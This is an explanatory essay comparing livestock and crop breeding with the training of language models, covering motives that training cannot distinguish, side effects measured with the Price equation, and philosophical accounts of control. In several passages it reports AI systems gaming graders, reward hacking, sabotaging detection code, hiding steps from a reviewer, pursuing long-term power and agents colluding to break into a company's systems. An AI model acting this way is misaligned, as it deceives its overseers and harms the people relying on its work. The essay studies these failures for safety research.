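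Suppose a developer trains a model on 100 programming tasks and rewards it when its program passes an automatic test. Ten of the tasks are too hard for the model, but their tests check only a few known inputs, so a program that lists the expected answers will pass. The model would score 90 if it always tried to write working programs and 100 if it used this loophole on the ten hard tasks, so training would push it toward using the loophole.

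A model could score 100 for at least three reasons. It might aim for the score itself. It might aim for long-term power, and score well because it expects developers to release high-scoring models. Or it might have no overall aim, only a collection of habits that earned reward, such as making the visible examples come out right. A developer who sees only test results cannot tell these models apart. They might behave differently later, when a customer asks for a payroll program or the company lets the model work on training its successor.

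| Motive | 100 training tasks | Payroll program that nobody scores | Work on its successor's training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A high score | Passes all 100 | Saves effort once it is sure that nobody is scoring | Changes the scoring if this raises its own marks |
| Long-term power | Passes all 100 | Does good work to earn more trust | Tries to give the successor its own aims |
| Habits that earned reward | Passes all 100 | Handles the employees in the customer's examples and fails on others | Probably does routine work with familiar shortcuts |

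Adding more tasks of the same kind would not help. The developer could follow Christiano's suggestion and secretly score some tasks that appear to be unscored. This might expose the model that wants a high score and the one that relies on habits, if they believed those tasks were unscored. The model that wants power would still do good work, because it benefits from being trusted whether or not a task is scored.

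Cattle and sheep breeders had a similar problem with heavy muscling, which has different side effects depending on the gene that causes it. Breeders can now identify the gene with a DNA test, but AI developers have no equally reliable test for a model's motives.

In a 2026 clarification, Mallen explained why he thinks the differences matter. An AI that exploits loopholes out of habit is unlikely to carry out a competent plan in a situation unlike any in its training, but one that exploits them because it wants reward might find new and harmful ways of getting it as it becomes more capable. He also acknowledged that the model leaves out what happens when an AI reflects on its own aims, which he said might be the main influence on its motives. He expects AIs to influence one another after release, much as culture shapes human motives.

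The behavioral selection model addresses which motives selection can distinguish, but it does not show how common each motive is. Its central claim is hard to dispute, because two systems that behave identically in every test get identical scores. The bias towards simple rules may make some motives more likely than others, but nobody has shown that it favours the safe ones.

### Which parts of the comparison hold up

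The July 2026 essay *the evolution argument sucks* argues that direct evidence should replace analogies. Someone estimating the casualties of a particular war would start from past wars, but would rely on them much less after learning who was fighting and with what weapons. Similarly, the essay holds, people now know enough about trained models to stop reasoning from evolution. Direct evidence is available on several of the claimed similarities and differences between breeding and training.

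The MIRI staff member's point about starting stock is correct for pretraining, which begins with random weights. It is less accurate for the later stages, which begin with a base model that has learned from human writing. In reinforcement learning, developers often add a penalty that keeps the model close to that starting point, so, like breeders, they are limited in how much they can change it. Breeding can also change the stock more than he suggests, as it did with the Illinois maize. It remains uncertain how well developers know their starting stock, because a base model can imitate a great many characters, including hostile ones, and nobody has a complete list of them.

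Gradient descent takes smaller steps than selective breeding, but this does not mean that smaller steps lead to better motives. Whether they do depends on the reward and on how training generalises beyond its examples.

Christiano was right that developers, like breeders, choose the conditions of selection, whereas evolution did not, and even critics of his conclusion rarely deny this. But the results of selection may not last when the conditions change. Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) study this in *Alignment by Socialization* with a mathematical model of agents that can either complete a task or obey a rule of conduct when the two conflict. Agents that always pursue the task do best in a test environment that rewards only the task, but all their copies die out the first time an environment rewards conduct instead.

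Their model also shows how later training can undo good behaviour. In a simplified version, the probability that an agent breaks a rule equals the share of its past cases in which breaking it was rewarded. The count starts with one imaginary case each way. After 98 cases of being rewarded for obeying, the agent breaks the rule 1% of the time. Training that rewards only the task then raises this to 10% after ten cases and 50% after 98. If the agent had started with 998 cases of obedience, it would take 110 cases to reach 10% and 998 to reach 50%. Longer training in good conduct gives protection, but violations become common well before the agent's usual behaviour changes.

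A seed grower who stops pulling out odd-looking plants has a similar problem. Brennan and colleagues also ran experiments with small neural networks, where the results depended on both the training target and how much past experience the network kept. They caution that these experiments do not establish that the same process operates in the language models people use.

AI developers can correct a mistake faster than breeders can. OpenAI, for example, quickly withdrew a flattering version of GPT-4o. But developers also have less time to notice a fault before it reaches many people. New genes take many years to spread through a national herd, so breeders had more time to notice problems, although they did not always use that time.

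Language models can sometimes recognise a test, which foxes and weeds cannot do, and the comparison with breeding is weakest in those cases. Brennan and colleagues describe a more serious case from the summer of 2026, when OpenAI gave about 1,200 agents separate cybersecurity tasks. The agents set up a shared message board, and about 700 of them helped break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Independent investigators found that much of the agents' activity was aimed at understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them, but also recorded agents that refused or held back.

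These events show that an AI system in training can study the criterion used to select it, an important feature of present AI training that breeding lacks. They do not show what motivated the behaviour or how training produced it. An agent that wanted a high score and one that had only learned to look for loopholes might both have examined the grader.

Breeders have always understood their breeding programmes better than the animals did, but people training AI may have to judge a system far more capable than themselves. Christiano argued in 2018 that they need not do so unaided. They could use a system nearly as capable as the new one to guide its training, and build up in steps so that the gap between the two systems never becomes large. Breeding does not test this plan, because breeders never used one generation of animals to choose the next. The plan also requires each overseeing system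 to have the right motives, which people would have to judge largely from its behaviour.

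## Side effects of training measured in language models, 2025 to 2026

In 2025 and 2026 researchers began to measure how training changes traits that nobody had rewarded, so measurements as well as analogy now support the comparison with breeding. One of their tools is an equation from evolutionary biology, published by George Price in 1970, for how the average of any trait changes from one generation to the next. Soubki and colleagues show that it also describes how a language model changes during reinforcement learning.

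### The Price equation for a model's outputs

A model can give many different answers to a set of prompts, each with its own probability. Each answer gets a trait score s, for example 1 if it flatters the user and 0 if it doesn't. The trait level T is the average score, weighted by each answer's probability. In this example, a T of 0.4 means the model flatters the user 40% of the time.

A step of training changes the probabilities. Let ω be the factor by which it multiplies the probability of an answer, so that ω is 2 if the probability doubles and 0.5 if it halves. The probabilities add up to 1 both before and after the step, so the average of ω over the old answers must be 1. The new trait level is the average of ω × s. Writing E for an average over the old answers, the change is

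ΔT = E(ωs) − E(s).

The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. Because the average of ω is 1, the right-hand side is the covariance of ω and s:

ΔT = Cov(ω, s).

Suppose that 40% of a model's answers flatter the user and that training multiplies the probability of those answers by 1.2 on average. Flattering answers then make up 0.4 × 1.2 = 48% of the total. The covariance between flattery and the multiplier is 0.48 − 1 × 0.40 = 0.08, which equals the rise of eight percentage points. The calculation is the same whether the reward favoured flattery itself or correct answers that happened to be flattering.

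The full equation has a second part, for cases in which the scores themselves change:

ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E(ωΔs).

The first part is selection and the second is transmission. In the invented dairy herd, the selection part is the 1,400 kg of milk by which the chosen cows exceeded the average. Their calves are expected to exceed the old average by only 420 kg, so the transmission part is −980 kg, the loss from what the cows could not pass on. A flattering sentence is equally flattering whichever version of the model produces it, so the transmission part is zero for traits of the text.

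### Arithmetic with hints

Soubki and colleagues first tried the equation on a small model with half a billion weights. They trained it on arithmetic questions with four possible answers, such as (36 + 22) × 6. Except in some runs without hints, each prompt also included a hint from the user, such as "My guess is B." The hint was right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the run. A correct answer earned a reward of 1 and any other answer earned 0, whatever the hint. Each run used 12,800 answers, and the researchers did three runs for each condition.

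They then tested every model on the same 512 questions, asking each question twice with a different wrong hint each time. They measured how much more often a model chose a wrong option when the hint pointed to it than when the hint pointed to another wrong option. A model that ignores hints scores 0, and one that always copies them scores 1.

The models trained with hints that were right at least half the time came to follow almost every wrong hint. Those trained with hints that were right 10% or 25% of the time, or with no hints, ended up following almost none. The reason may be that copying only sometimes brings more reward than guessing. Guessing among four options is right 25% of the time, while copying a hint with 50% accuracy is right twice as often, so copying is an easy way for a model that is bad at arithmetic to get more reward. Copying is no better than guessing when hints are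 25% accurate, and worse when they are 10% accurate. The experiment didn't test accuracies between 25% and 50%, so where the change begins is unknown.

The paper classifies copying as a hitchhiker trait because the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. It compares such traits with the coats and ears of the Siberian foxes, a disputed example. But copying good hints produced correct answers during training, much as a large appetite made broilers heavier. The paper's simulation is a purer case of hitchhiking because the trait had no effect on the reward. The practical danger is the same in both cases. A model that always copies hints that are 90% accurate gets 90% of those questions right, and a developer would discover the copying only by deliberately giving it wrong hints.

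### Features inside the model

A second experiment tracked traits that are not visible in the text. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks down the activity in one layer of a network into thousands of separate features. They applied it to a model with two billion weights as it solved school-level word problems, and checked which features tended to be active when the answer was right. They then chose five features that correlated positively with correctness (about 0.25 to 0.27), five that correlated negatively (about −0.37 to −0.40) and five with almost no correlation. They did not need to know what any of the features meant.

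They then trained the model for 20 updates, again rewarding only correct answers. They changed only the layers after the one they were measuring, so that a given text would always produce the same feature scores. The share of correct answers in training rose from about 16% to 63%. The positively correlated features generally became more active and the negatively correlated ones less active, mostly within the first five updates. The other five features stayed near their starting levels overall, although some moved for a time.

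For the ten strongly correlated features, a measurement made before training therefore indicated the direction of the change but not its size. Breeders can roughly estimate the size of a side effect in their animals from a genetic correlation.

When the researchers repeated the experiment and trained all the layers, the same text could produce different activity in the model from one update to the next, so transmission was no longer zero. Over the first three updates of one run, selection raised the average activity of one feature by about 0.10, while transmission lowered it by about 0.15. The average therefore fell even though answers that had strongly activated the feature were becoming more common, and anyone who looked only at the total change would have concluded that training disfavoured the feature. The model may come to represent the same thing differently during training, so a developer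 who wants to use an internal feature as an alarm may have to find it again.

### Why the equation does not forecast

In both experiments, the change calculated from the Price equation closely matched the separately measured change. In the hint experiment, the two differed by less than 0.033 on average at the end of training. For the internal features, the calculated and measured changes had a correlation of 0.98 when the measured layer was held fixed.

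The equation is an identity, like the rule that a bank balance changes by the deposits minus the withdrawals, so these results do not test whether it is true. They are not predictions either, because the researchers needed the updated model to calculate ω. They compared the probabilities of the same answers before and after the update. A mismatch would have revealed a programming mistake or too small a sample. The good match shows that about a thousand sampled answers or fewer can be enough to account for the change in a model with too many possible answers to list. Soubki and colleagues describe the equation as an accounting mechanism and not a way to forecast training.

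Biologists have argued about the same limitation. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, reports that critics compared the equation to the footballer Johan Cruyff's advice to score one more goal than your opponent, which is always true but unhelpful. Frank had himself called the equation a mathematical tautology, but he argues that restating a quantity in another form can reveal relations that were hard to see. He accepts that the abstract equation does not contain enough information to follow a population through several rounds of selection.

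A forecast needs a further assumption about where ω comes from. Breeders assume a certain heritability, which worked fairly well over one generation of Illinois maize but badly over many generations. Soubki and colleagues leave finding a comparable assumption for language models to later work. This may be harder. A breeder directly chooses which animals reproduce, but a developer sets only the reward, and the change in an answer's probability also depends on how training alters the weights.

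The researchers do suggest a remedy, which they have not tested. A developer could subtract a penalty for an unwanted trait from the reward:

new reward = task reward − λ × trait score,

where λ sets the size of the penalty. This has the same form as the selection index for milk and calving interval, and it likewise works only for traits that somebody measures. They also recommend tracking unwanted traits throughout training and not only in the finished model.

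### What gradient descent shares with selection

Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, uses the Price equation to relate natural selection to the methods that train neural networks. The equation's selection term is the variance of a trait in a population multiplied by a slope, which is the increase in an individual's relative success per unit of the trait. If the variance is 4 and the slope is 0.05, selection raises the trait's average by 0.2. If the variance is zero, selection does not change the average, whatever the slope.

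Now imagine a population whose members become more and more alike. The slope that a biologist would estimate by comparing individuals turns into one that a mathematician can calculate at a single point. Gradient descent uses this slope and changes each weight by

change = step size × slope.

In gradient descent, the step size plays the role that variance among the animals plays in breeding. A breeder can move a herd only in directions in which the animals already differ, but gradient descent needs only one model and can move its weights in directions in which no other model's weights have moved.

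Breeding and gradient descent also obtain the slope differently. A breeder has to raise and measure many animals. Frank describes the computing equivalent as black-box optimisation, in which a programmer who cannot calculate the slope has to test each candidate. Gradient descent makes full use of the network's internals, calculating the slope for every weight by working backwards from the score, though the person running it may not know what any of the weights do. A comparable tool for breeders, which genomic selection only partly provides, would show for every gene in a single cow whether slightly more of its product would increase her milk, but not necessarily why.

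Reinforcement learning combines trial with calculation. The model writes whole answers and receives scores for them, and the algorithm then uses the scores to calculate how to adjust the weights. Because all of a model's answers depend on the same weights, the adjustment can also change its answers to prompts unrelated to the training task.

Frank stresses that his law is a mathematical structure, not an empirical hypothesis. It explains why selection and gradient descent can share an equation, but only experiments on trained models can show whether their side effects are similar in kind or size to those in bred animals.

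### Narrow training with broad effects

The best-known side effect is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly much more widely. Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and did not warn the user. On a selected set of open questions unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including claims that AI should enslave humans, while the original GPT-4o gave none.

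According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a follow-up study, the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in an open model made for coding. It did not appear when the examples contained secure code, or when they presented the insecure code as educational material. The educational examples show that insecure code alone was not enough to cause the wider change, and that the setting in which the assistant wrote it also mattered. A developer who checked only the code would have had no reason to expect one of the two sets of insecure code to do more harm than the other.

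Betley and colleagues chose the bad examples themselves and trained the model to imitate them. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, found a similar spread after reinforcement learning. Reward hacking means earning reward through a flaw in the scoring without doing the intended task, like the programs in Mallen and Shlegeris's example that only list the expected answers. The researchers first gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on programming tests, such as ending the program early with a code that the test software treats as success. They then trained the model on coding tasks from Anthropic's real training in which such tricks would work.

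The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. It also began to cooperate with malicious users and to reason about harmful goals, though it was not rewarded for either. When they had it work on code meant to detect reward hacking, it tried to sabotage that code 12% of the time.

The researchers then gave the model ordinary safety training, using prompts that resembled chats. Afterwards it behaved well in tests that looked like chats but still misbehaved when it used software tools to carry out tasks. More varied safety training worked better, as did preventing the cheating.

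MacDiarmid and colleagues had taught the model about the tricks and picked tasks that allowed them, so the 12% is not an estimate of how often ordinary training produces sabotage. The result does show that realistic training tasks can have a side effect this serious. Soubki and colleagues suggest that emergent misalignment could also arise through hitchhiking. Their experiments involved copied hints and unlabelled features in small models, which are too different from sabotage to establish this.

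### Inoculation prompting

One remedy for this spread is to ask for the bad behaviour during training. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers and colleagues (2025) add a request for it to each training prompt, such as an instruction to write code that works only on the test case provided, and leave the request out when the model is in use. They hypothesise that a model trained to misbehave on request will not learn to misbehave without one. Before training, they try several instructions on the model and choose the one that best brings out the behaviour.

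A separate paper by Tan and colleagues (2025), also called *Inoculation Prompting*, used a single general instruction that described the model as a malicious, evil assistant. The instruction almost completely removed the emergent misalignment that came from training on three narrow sets of examples, but the models still learned the narrow behaviours.

Wichers and colleagues tested the method only in fine-tuning, but MacDiarmid and colleagues also used it in reinforcement learning. They changed one line of the prompt to make reward hacking acceptable, which reduced the final misalignment by 75 to 90%, even though the model still cheated more than 99% of the time.

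A model can therefore learn to cheat without learning the wider misbehaviour. The link between the two depended heavily on how the training prompts presented the cheating, so it was less rigid than the link between two traits that a single gene affects. However, inoculation does not reduce the cheating itself, so a developer who wants working programs still has to repair the tests.

### Changes that selection did not cause

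Developers often generate several answers with a model, use an automatic score to pick one, and train the model on it. This can be a form of consistency training, which makes a model's answers more consistent without requiring people to supply correct ones. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute tested its effect on models that already had a fault. They trained 108 open models to misbehave in one of four ways, then applied seven consistency methods in 602 runs.

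When models were trained on answers they had generated, reward hacking fell in 63% of runs and emergent misalignment fell in 72%. Sycophancy fell in only 25% and usually increased. The fourth fault, reliance on misleading cues in restaurant reviews, fell in half the runs. The sycophantic models had learned to confirm users' answers to math problems by training on examples in which the users were always right, much as the other models had learned to copy good hints.

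Selection was an obvious possible cause, and Africa and Mani worked out what effect it could have. Picking the highest-scoring of several answers to a prompt makes misalignment more common if high-scoring answers are more likely to be misaligned, and rarer if they are less likely to be. But if 30% of answers are misaligned at every score, picking the best of 16 still gives a misaligned answer 30% of the time. This agrees with the Price equation, in which selection changes a trait only if the trait varies together with ω.

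In most cases the share of misaligned answers differed by less than ten percentage points between low and high scores. In an experiment on reward hacking, the researchers also varied the number of candidate answers from 16 down to one. With only one candidate there is no selection, yet the reduction in reward hacking was among the largest. They concluded that selection by score was not the main cause. Training on a new collection of answers, with its own prompts and style, seems to have mattered more.

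Sycophancy is a partial exception. It fell by 0.7 percentage points when models were trained on a single unscored answer to each prompt. It rose by 4.2 points when the method picked the answer the model was most confident in, and by 7.8 points when the model revised its own draft. Africa and Mani say the causes are not yet fully explained.

The starting model made a large difference too. Sycophancy rose by an average of 19.8 points in base versions of the Llama model but hardly changed in versions already trained as assistants.

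A separate test measured the models' compliance with harmful requests on a scale from 0 to 1. Consistency training raised the average score from 0.003 to 0.113, and the score rose in 489 of 494 runs. Compliance usually increased even where the training had reduced the fault under study.

### Repair by trial

A developer who can measure a side effect can select against it without knowing its cause, as dairy breeders did with poor fertility. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents do this. For each of ten faults, including deception, sycophancy and reward hacking, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 searched for a training method to reduce it in a small model. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes, received a score and tried again, for up to 48 hours. The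 agents shared their results, so each could build on what worked for the others.

The candidates here are training methods, selected by a score from three to five tests of the fault. For each test, the researchers calculated the fraction of the gap between the original model and a perfect result that the method closed. They combined these fractions using the geometric mean, which multiplies them together and takes a root. A method that closes 80%, 80% and 5% of the gaps on three tests has an ordinary average of 55% but a geometric mean of 32%. It therefore ranks below a method that closes half of each gap, which scores 50% on either measure. This gave an agent little to gain from doing very well on some tests and neglecting others. The researchers also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

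For all ten faults, the top-scoring method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The methods the researchers selected for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and they reduced the fault in almost all of the longer simulated conversations. When the agents worked on only one test, the improvement did not carry over to others.

The researchers compared the agents with 28 people experienced in AI safety, who had up to eight hours to write down an idea for one of seven faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for every fault, taking about six hours on average. But the people could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, which makes it look better than it is. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat this as a direct comparison.

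The agents also cheated sometimes. The researchers found and excluded cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 records of the agents' work, though their monitoring may have missed other cases. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance, some built training data to imitate the test, and some hid a forbidden step from the automatic reviewer.

All ten faults already had public tests, and Chen and colleagues limit their claim to such well-characterised failures. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) covers harder cases, where people cannot easily judge whether research is right. It argues that automated research could produce convincing work with serious errors that neither people nor agents notice, even if no agent is trying to sabotage it. Developers would then be confident in a model that was still misaligned. Trying more methods would not help with a fault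 that none of the tests detects.

### Repair guided by internal features

The alternative is to find something inside the model that corresponds to the fault and act on it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on training models from human preferences, describes one way to do this, persona vectors, which researchers introduced that year. To compute a persona vector, researchers have a model answer the same kind of question in two ways, for instance as an evil character and as a good one. They average the model's internal activity over each set of answers and subtract one average from the other. The difference is a direction in the model's activity associated with the trait. Developers can watch for activity in this direction, or subtract some of it while the model is in use to weaken the trait.

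They can also add the vector during training and remove it afterwards, which resembles inoculation prompting. The vector already pushes the model towards evil answers, so training needs to change the weights less in that direction. *Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods by training a model with seven billion weights on harmful answers. Another model then rated how evil the trained model's answers were on a scale from 0 to 100.

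| Defence during training | Evil score, moderately harmful data | Evil score, strongly harmful data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3 | 91.7 |
| Persona vector | 1.3 | 33.3 |
| Inoculation prompts | 2.0 | 31.6 |

Random vectors of the same strength gave almost no protection, so the protection depended on the vector's direction. The two methods differed more when the model was already evil. In a model already trained on the strongly harmful data, adding the persona vector during further training on such data lowered the score by 61 points compared with no defence, while inoculation with a mixture of three prompts lowered it by less than one point. A single fixed prompt usually works better than a mixture, but in a moderately evil model it still removed much less of the trait than the vector did.

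Both defences also interfered with learning a harmless habit. Grant and colleagues wrote all the harmful training answers in capital letters and checked whether the model still learned to write that way. Without a defence, 99.4% of its letters were capitals. At the strengths used in the table, this fell to 50.8% with the persona vector and 54.8% with inoculation. Stronger versions blocked nearly all of the evil and also stopped the model from learning to write in capitals. A developer who used these defences to filter out a bad trait might therefore lose something useful from the same data.

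Grant and colleagues also looked at why the persona vector works. Training normally pushed the model's activity further in the evil direction, and adding the vector reversed that push. Forcing the push in either direction made the model more or less evil, as they had expected, which is good evidence that the push is a cause of the behavior. But removing that part of the push only weakened the vector's protection, and inoculation worked as well as before. They conclude that the push is one effect among others, so even a repair guided by internal features relies partly on processes its makers cannot explain.

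These studies don't show whether repair by trial or repair by internal features is better, since they used different models and measured different faults. The two approaches also overlap. Chen and colleagues let their agents use any kind of training intervention, which could include persona vectors, and Grant and colleagues judged their vectors by scoring the model's answers. Both approaches start from a fault that somebody has already named, since even to build a persona vector, a researcher needs a description and examples of the trait, but doesn't need to know its cause.

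## Whether steering without understanding counts as control

Dairy breeders reversed the decline in their cows' fertility without working out its biological cause, and AI developers have reduced faults in language models in much the same way. Both groups seem to have had some control over these results. But breeders had also caused the fertility decline, which most of them did not notice for decades, and it is less obvious that they controlled that. Philosophers who write about moral responsibility similarly have to decide which of the things a person brings about were under that person's control.

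### Guidance control and regulative control

*Responsibility, Control, and Omissions* (Fischer, 1997) uses the example of a driver to distinguish two kinds of control. A driver who decides to turn right and steers the car round the corner has guidance control. If he could also have turned left, he has regulative control as well. Suppose the steering has a hidden fault, so that if he tried to go any other way, the car would veer right exactly as it does now. He never tries, so he still has guidance control because he steers the car round the corner, but he has lost regulative control.

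Fischer developed this account with Mark Ravizza, and they argue that moral responsibility requires only guidance control. A person has guidance control of an action if it comes from their own process of deciding and that process responds to reasons. Fischer and Ravizza test this by considering what the same kind of process would do if the person had a good reason to act differently. The person need not respond to every such reason, because otherwise nobody could blame weak-willed people for what they do. But the person must recognise reasons in a fairly coherent pattern and be able to act on at least one of them.

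People are also responsible for what their actions cause. Fischer and Ravizza (1998), in *Responsibility for Consequences*, mention the captain of the Exxon Valdez, an oil tanker that ran aground off Alaska in 1989. People asked whether he was responsible for the oil slick as well as for how he steered. On the account given of such cases, he is responsible for the slick only if his own process of deciding responds to reasons. The outside process that leads from his movements to the slick must also be sensitive to what he does, so that a different movement would have had a different result.

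In *The Inevitable* (1992), Fischer and Ravizza apply the idea of guidance control to two invented cases. In the first, Sam decides to murder the mayor and shoots him. Sam's friend Jack had secretly put a device in Sam's brain that would have made him do it if he had wavered, but he didn't waver, so the device did nothing. Sam could not have prevented the death, but on Fischer and Ravizza's account he still has guidance control of it. They set aside backup causes that never acted, and without the device the mayor would have lived if Sam had not fired. In the second case, Elizabeth has launched a missile at Washington, and Joan can only deflect it to a less populous part of the city. Joan controls which part of Washington it hits, but not whether it hits the city.

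Neither stage requires anyone to know the mechanism. The driver must know that the wheel turns the car, since otherwise wanting to go left would give him no reason to turn the wheel, but he does not need to know how the steering works. Whether the car would have gone elsewhere does not depend on what anyone understands about it.

Fischer and Ravizza treat knowledge as a separate condition of responsibility. They follow Aristotle, who held that people act voluntarily if nothing compels them and they are not ignorant of what they are doing. So someone can have guidance control of something they never thought about. Suppose the driver's right turn wakes a baby. He would have turned left if given a reason to, and then the baby would have stayed asleep, so he meets both requirements. Nobody would blame him, because he could not have known about the baby.

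### Four outcomes for a breeder

The Illinois maize experiment is one of the clearest cases in breeding of control over a target trait. The experimenters bred two strains from one variety, one with far more oil and the other with far less. Philosophers usually have to imagine the result of a different choice, but the Illinois researchers made both choices and grew the results. A farmer who saves seed from fruit that grew large only because of rich soil has no such control, because the next crop will be the same size whichever fruit he picks. The missile example is similar, since the missile will hit Washington whatever Joan does.

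A breeder who measures a side effect can usually control it by giving up some of the gain she wants. In the invented dairy herd, the farmer could stop the calving interval from lengthening by accepting less milk. If she chooses the milk instead, she has knowingly accepted the longer intervals and is responsible for them. Pig breeders could avoid the risks of the halothane mutation only by giving up all the leanness it brought.

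Breeders also had guidance control over the unmeasured decline in dairy fertility. They chose bulls for reasons, and if they had chosen other bulls, the cows would have been more fertile. Whether they had regulative control depends on what counts as the power to do otherwise. Someone who doesn't know a safe's combination can still turn the dial to the right numbers, so in one sense they can open it, but they can't open it on purpose. Similarly, some of the available bulls would have improved fertility, but breeders without fertility records couldn't tell which.

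Their responsibility therefore depends on whether they should have kept records. Norway was already keeping them in the early 1970s, so a breeder in 1995 had much less excuse for ignorance than one in 1955.

In *A Problem for Guidance Control*, Todd and Tognazzini (2008) argue that a person can meet Fischer and Ravizza's conditions while acting against a reason he could not have recognised, and that such a person is not responsible. The breeder of 1955 fits this description. She might have responded sensibly to prices and feed costs, but she could not have recognised a slow inherited decline. Fischer and Ravizza could reply that she fails the separate condition of knowledge. On either view, her lack of information excuses her.

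The maize blight of 1970 exposed a weakness that showed only in new conditions. Seed companies had chosen the Texas cytoplasm, and the new fungus would have done less damage to ordinary maize. On Fischer and Ravizza's account, the companies had guidance control of the loss, because the comparison leaves out only events that did not happen, and the fungus did occur. The companies could not have bred against a weakness they did not know about, but they could have avoided relying on one cytoplasm for most of the crop, which would have limited the damage from many possible weaknesses without anyone having to foresee a particular one. They were partly responsible, since they had a warning from the Philippines, although results in their own fields seemed to contradict it.

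| Outcome | Guidance control | Regulative control | Foresight | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target trait: oil in maize | Yes | Yes, in both directions | Good for the next generation, poor for the long run | Yes |
| Measured side effect: calving interval in the invented herd | Yes | Yes, at a cost in milk | Yes | Yes |
| Unmeasured side effect: dairy fertility | Yes | Not on purpose until someone keeps records | No | Depends on whether breeders should have kept records |
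| Weakness in new conditions: maize blight | Yes | Only by spreading the risk beforehand or replacing the seed afterwards | Very little | Partial |

When people ask whether breeders or AI developers are in control, they want to know whether the selector could have got a different result on purpose. That takes regulative control and enough foresight to use it. Guidance control can't be what they are worried about, because it is present in every row of the table.

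### Four outcomes for a developer

A company that trains a model to program has much the same control over that skill as the maize breeders had over their target trait. It can train versions with different rewards and compare them. If it measures a side effect such as sycophancy, it can penalise it and see what else gets worse. It has only the kind of control over unmeasured hitchhiker traits that the driver had over the baby's sleep.

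The flattery in one version of OpenAI's GPT-4o falls between a measured side effect and an unmeasured one, because the company had no release test for sycophancy but its staff knew of the risk. The missing test is therefore a weak excuse. By quickly withdrawing the version, OpenAI showed that it still had regulative control over whether people used the model, though it had not used that control before the launch.

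A developer can lose more control than a breeder when conditions change. In Mallen and Shlegeris's example, a model does well in tests only because doing so helps it gain long-term power, and it would keep that motive whichever tests the developer picked. A different training method might change the motive, but a developer who cannot measure motives would be guessing at which method to use. The developer can still decide not to release the model, and can therefore be responsible for harm that could happen only after release, even without any control over the motive behind it.

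Guidance and regulative control can also belong to different people. Fischer mentions a driving-school car with dual controls, in which the instructor would take over if the student turned the wrong way. While the student drives well, the instructor has power over the car without steering it. The instructor has to see a mistake in time and have brakes that work, but does not have to understand the engine or the student's mind. A company that monitors a released model is in a similar position. It cannot see a mistake in time if an AI agent acts faster than anyone can check or hides what it has done.

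### Whether a good regulator must be a model

The best-known argument that control requires understanding comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, set out to prove that regulating a system well requires building a model of it. If they are right, a breeder or developer without a model can succeed only by luck.

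They measure a regulator's success by the entropy of the outcomes, which is zero if the outcome is always the same and rises as outcomes become less predictable. Suppose half of all days are cold and half are mild, and a greenhouse stays at 20 degrees if the gardener heats it on cold days and not on mild ones. A gardener who forgets the heating on one cold day in ten gets 20 degrees on 95% of days and a cold greenhouse on the other 5%. The entropy is then about 0.29 bits, compared with zero if she never forgets.

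The proof generalises this example. If a regulator responds to the same event in ways that lead to different outcomes, it can always lower the entropy by shifting towards the response whose outcome is already more common. The best regulator's responses to any one event must therefore all lead to the same outcome, so it can drop all but one of them without doing worse. The result is a list with one response for each event. Conant and Ashby call a regulator that follows such a list a model of the system.

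Conant and Ashby's theorem requires much less than their title suggests. The gardener's list has two entries, heat when it is cold and do nothing when it is mild, and doesn't explain why glass loses heat. Conant and Ashby compare their sense of "model" to a way of matching "Black Boxes" by their inputs and outputs alone. A selection index easily meets this requirement because it gives every combination of milk and calving records a definite score. The theorem also covers only the simplest of the best regulators. Others may do equally well without being models, though Conant and Ashby consider them unnecessarily complex.

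Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, agree that Conant and Ashby's original proof does not establish what its title claims. They prove a different theorem, in which an observer can describe any good regulator as having beliefs about its surroundings and updating them consistently. But the beliefs may be trivial. An observer can describe a doorstop, which regulates a door, as believing that the door is somewhere it should be, and this belief never changes. If even a doorstop has a model in this sense, the theorem cannot show that a selector needs to understand anything. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) adds that Conant and Ashby's premises are highly unlikely to hold in real settings.

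The paper's qualifications give a defender of the argument better support. The proof assumes that the frequencies of events in the system stay constant. If they change slowly, Conant and Ashby say, the regulator needs a model that changes with them. Breeders do something like this when they re-estimate heritabilities and marker effects. A sudden change is harder to handle, because a list made from past records may have no entry for it. Some knowledge of the mechanism can help, as it did in Leng's forecasts of oil in maize. But even with a complete account of the Texas cytoplasm, the seed companies would also have needed to know about the new fungus's toxin to foresee the danger.

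Conant and Ashby also distinguish between correcting an error and preventing it. In their example, one centre in a cow's brain raises heat production once her blood has cooled. Normally, nerves in her skin detect cold air first, and her body responds before her blood temperature falls. Conant and Ashby call correction after the fact "primitive and demonstrably inferior", because some error must occur before it can begin. Dairy breeders outside Norway mostly corrected fertility problems after they appeared, and OpenAI did the same with GPT-4o's problems. That is good enough when people can survive the error and undo it. To prevent an error, a selector needs advance information about its cause but does not need to know the mechanism. For example, a farmer who knows a genetic correlation can adjust her selection index before the calving interval lengthens.

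### Meaningful human control

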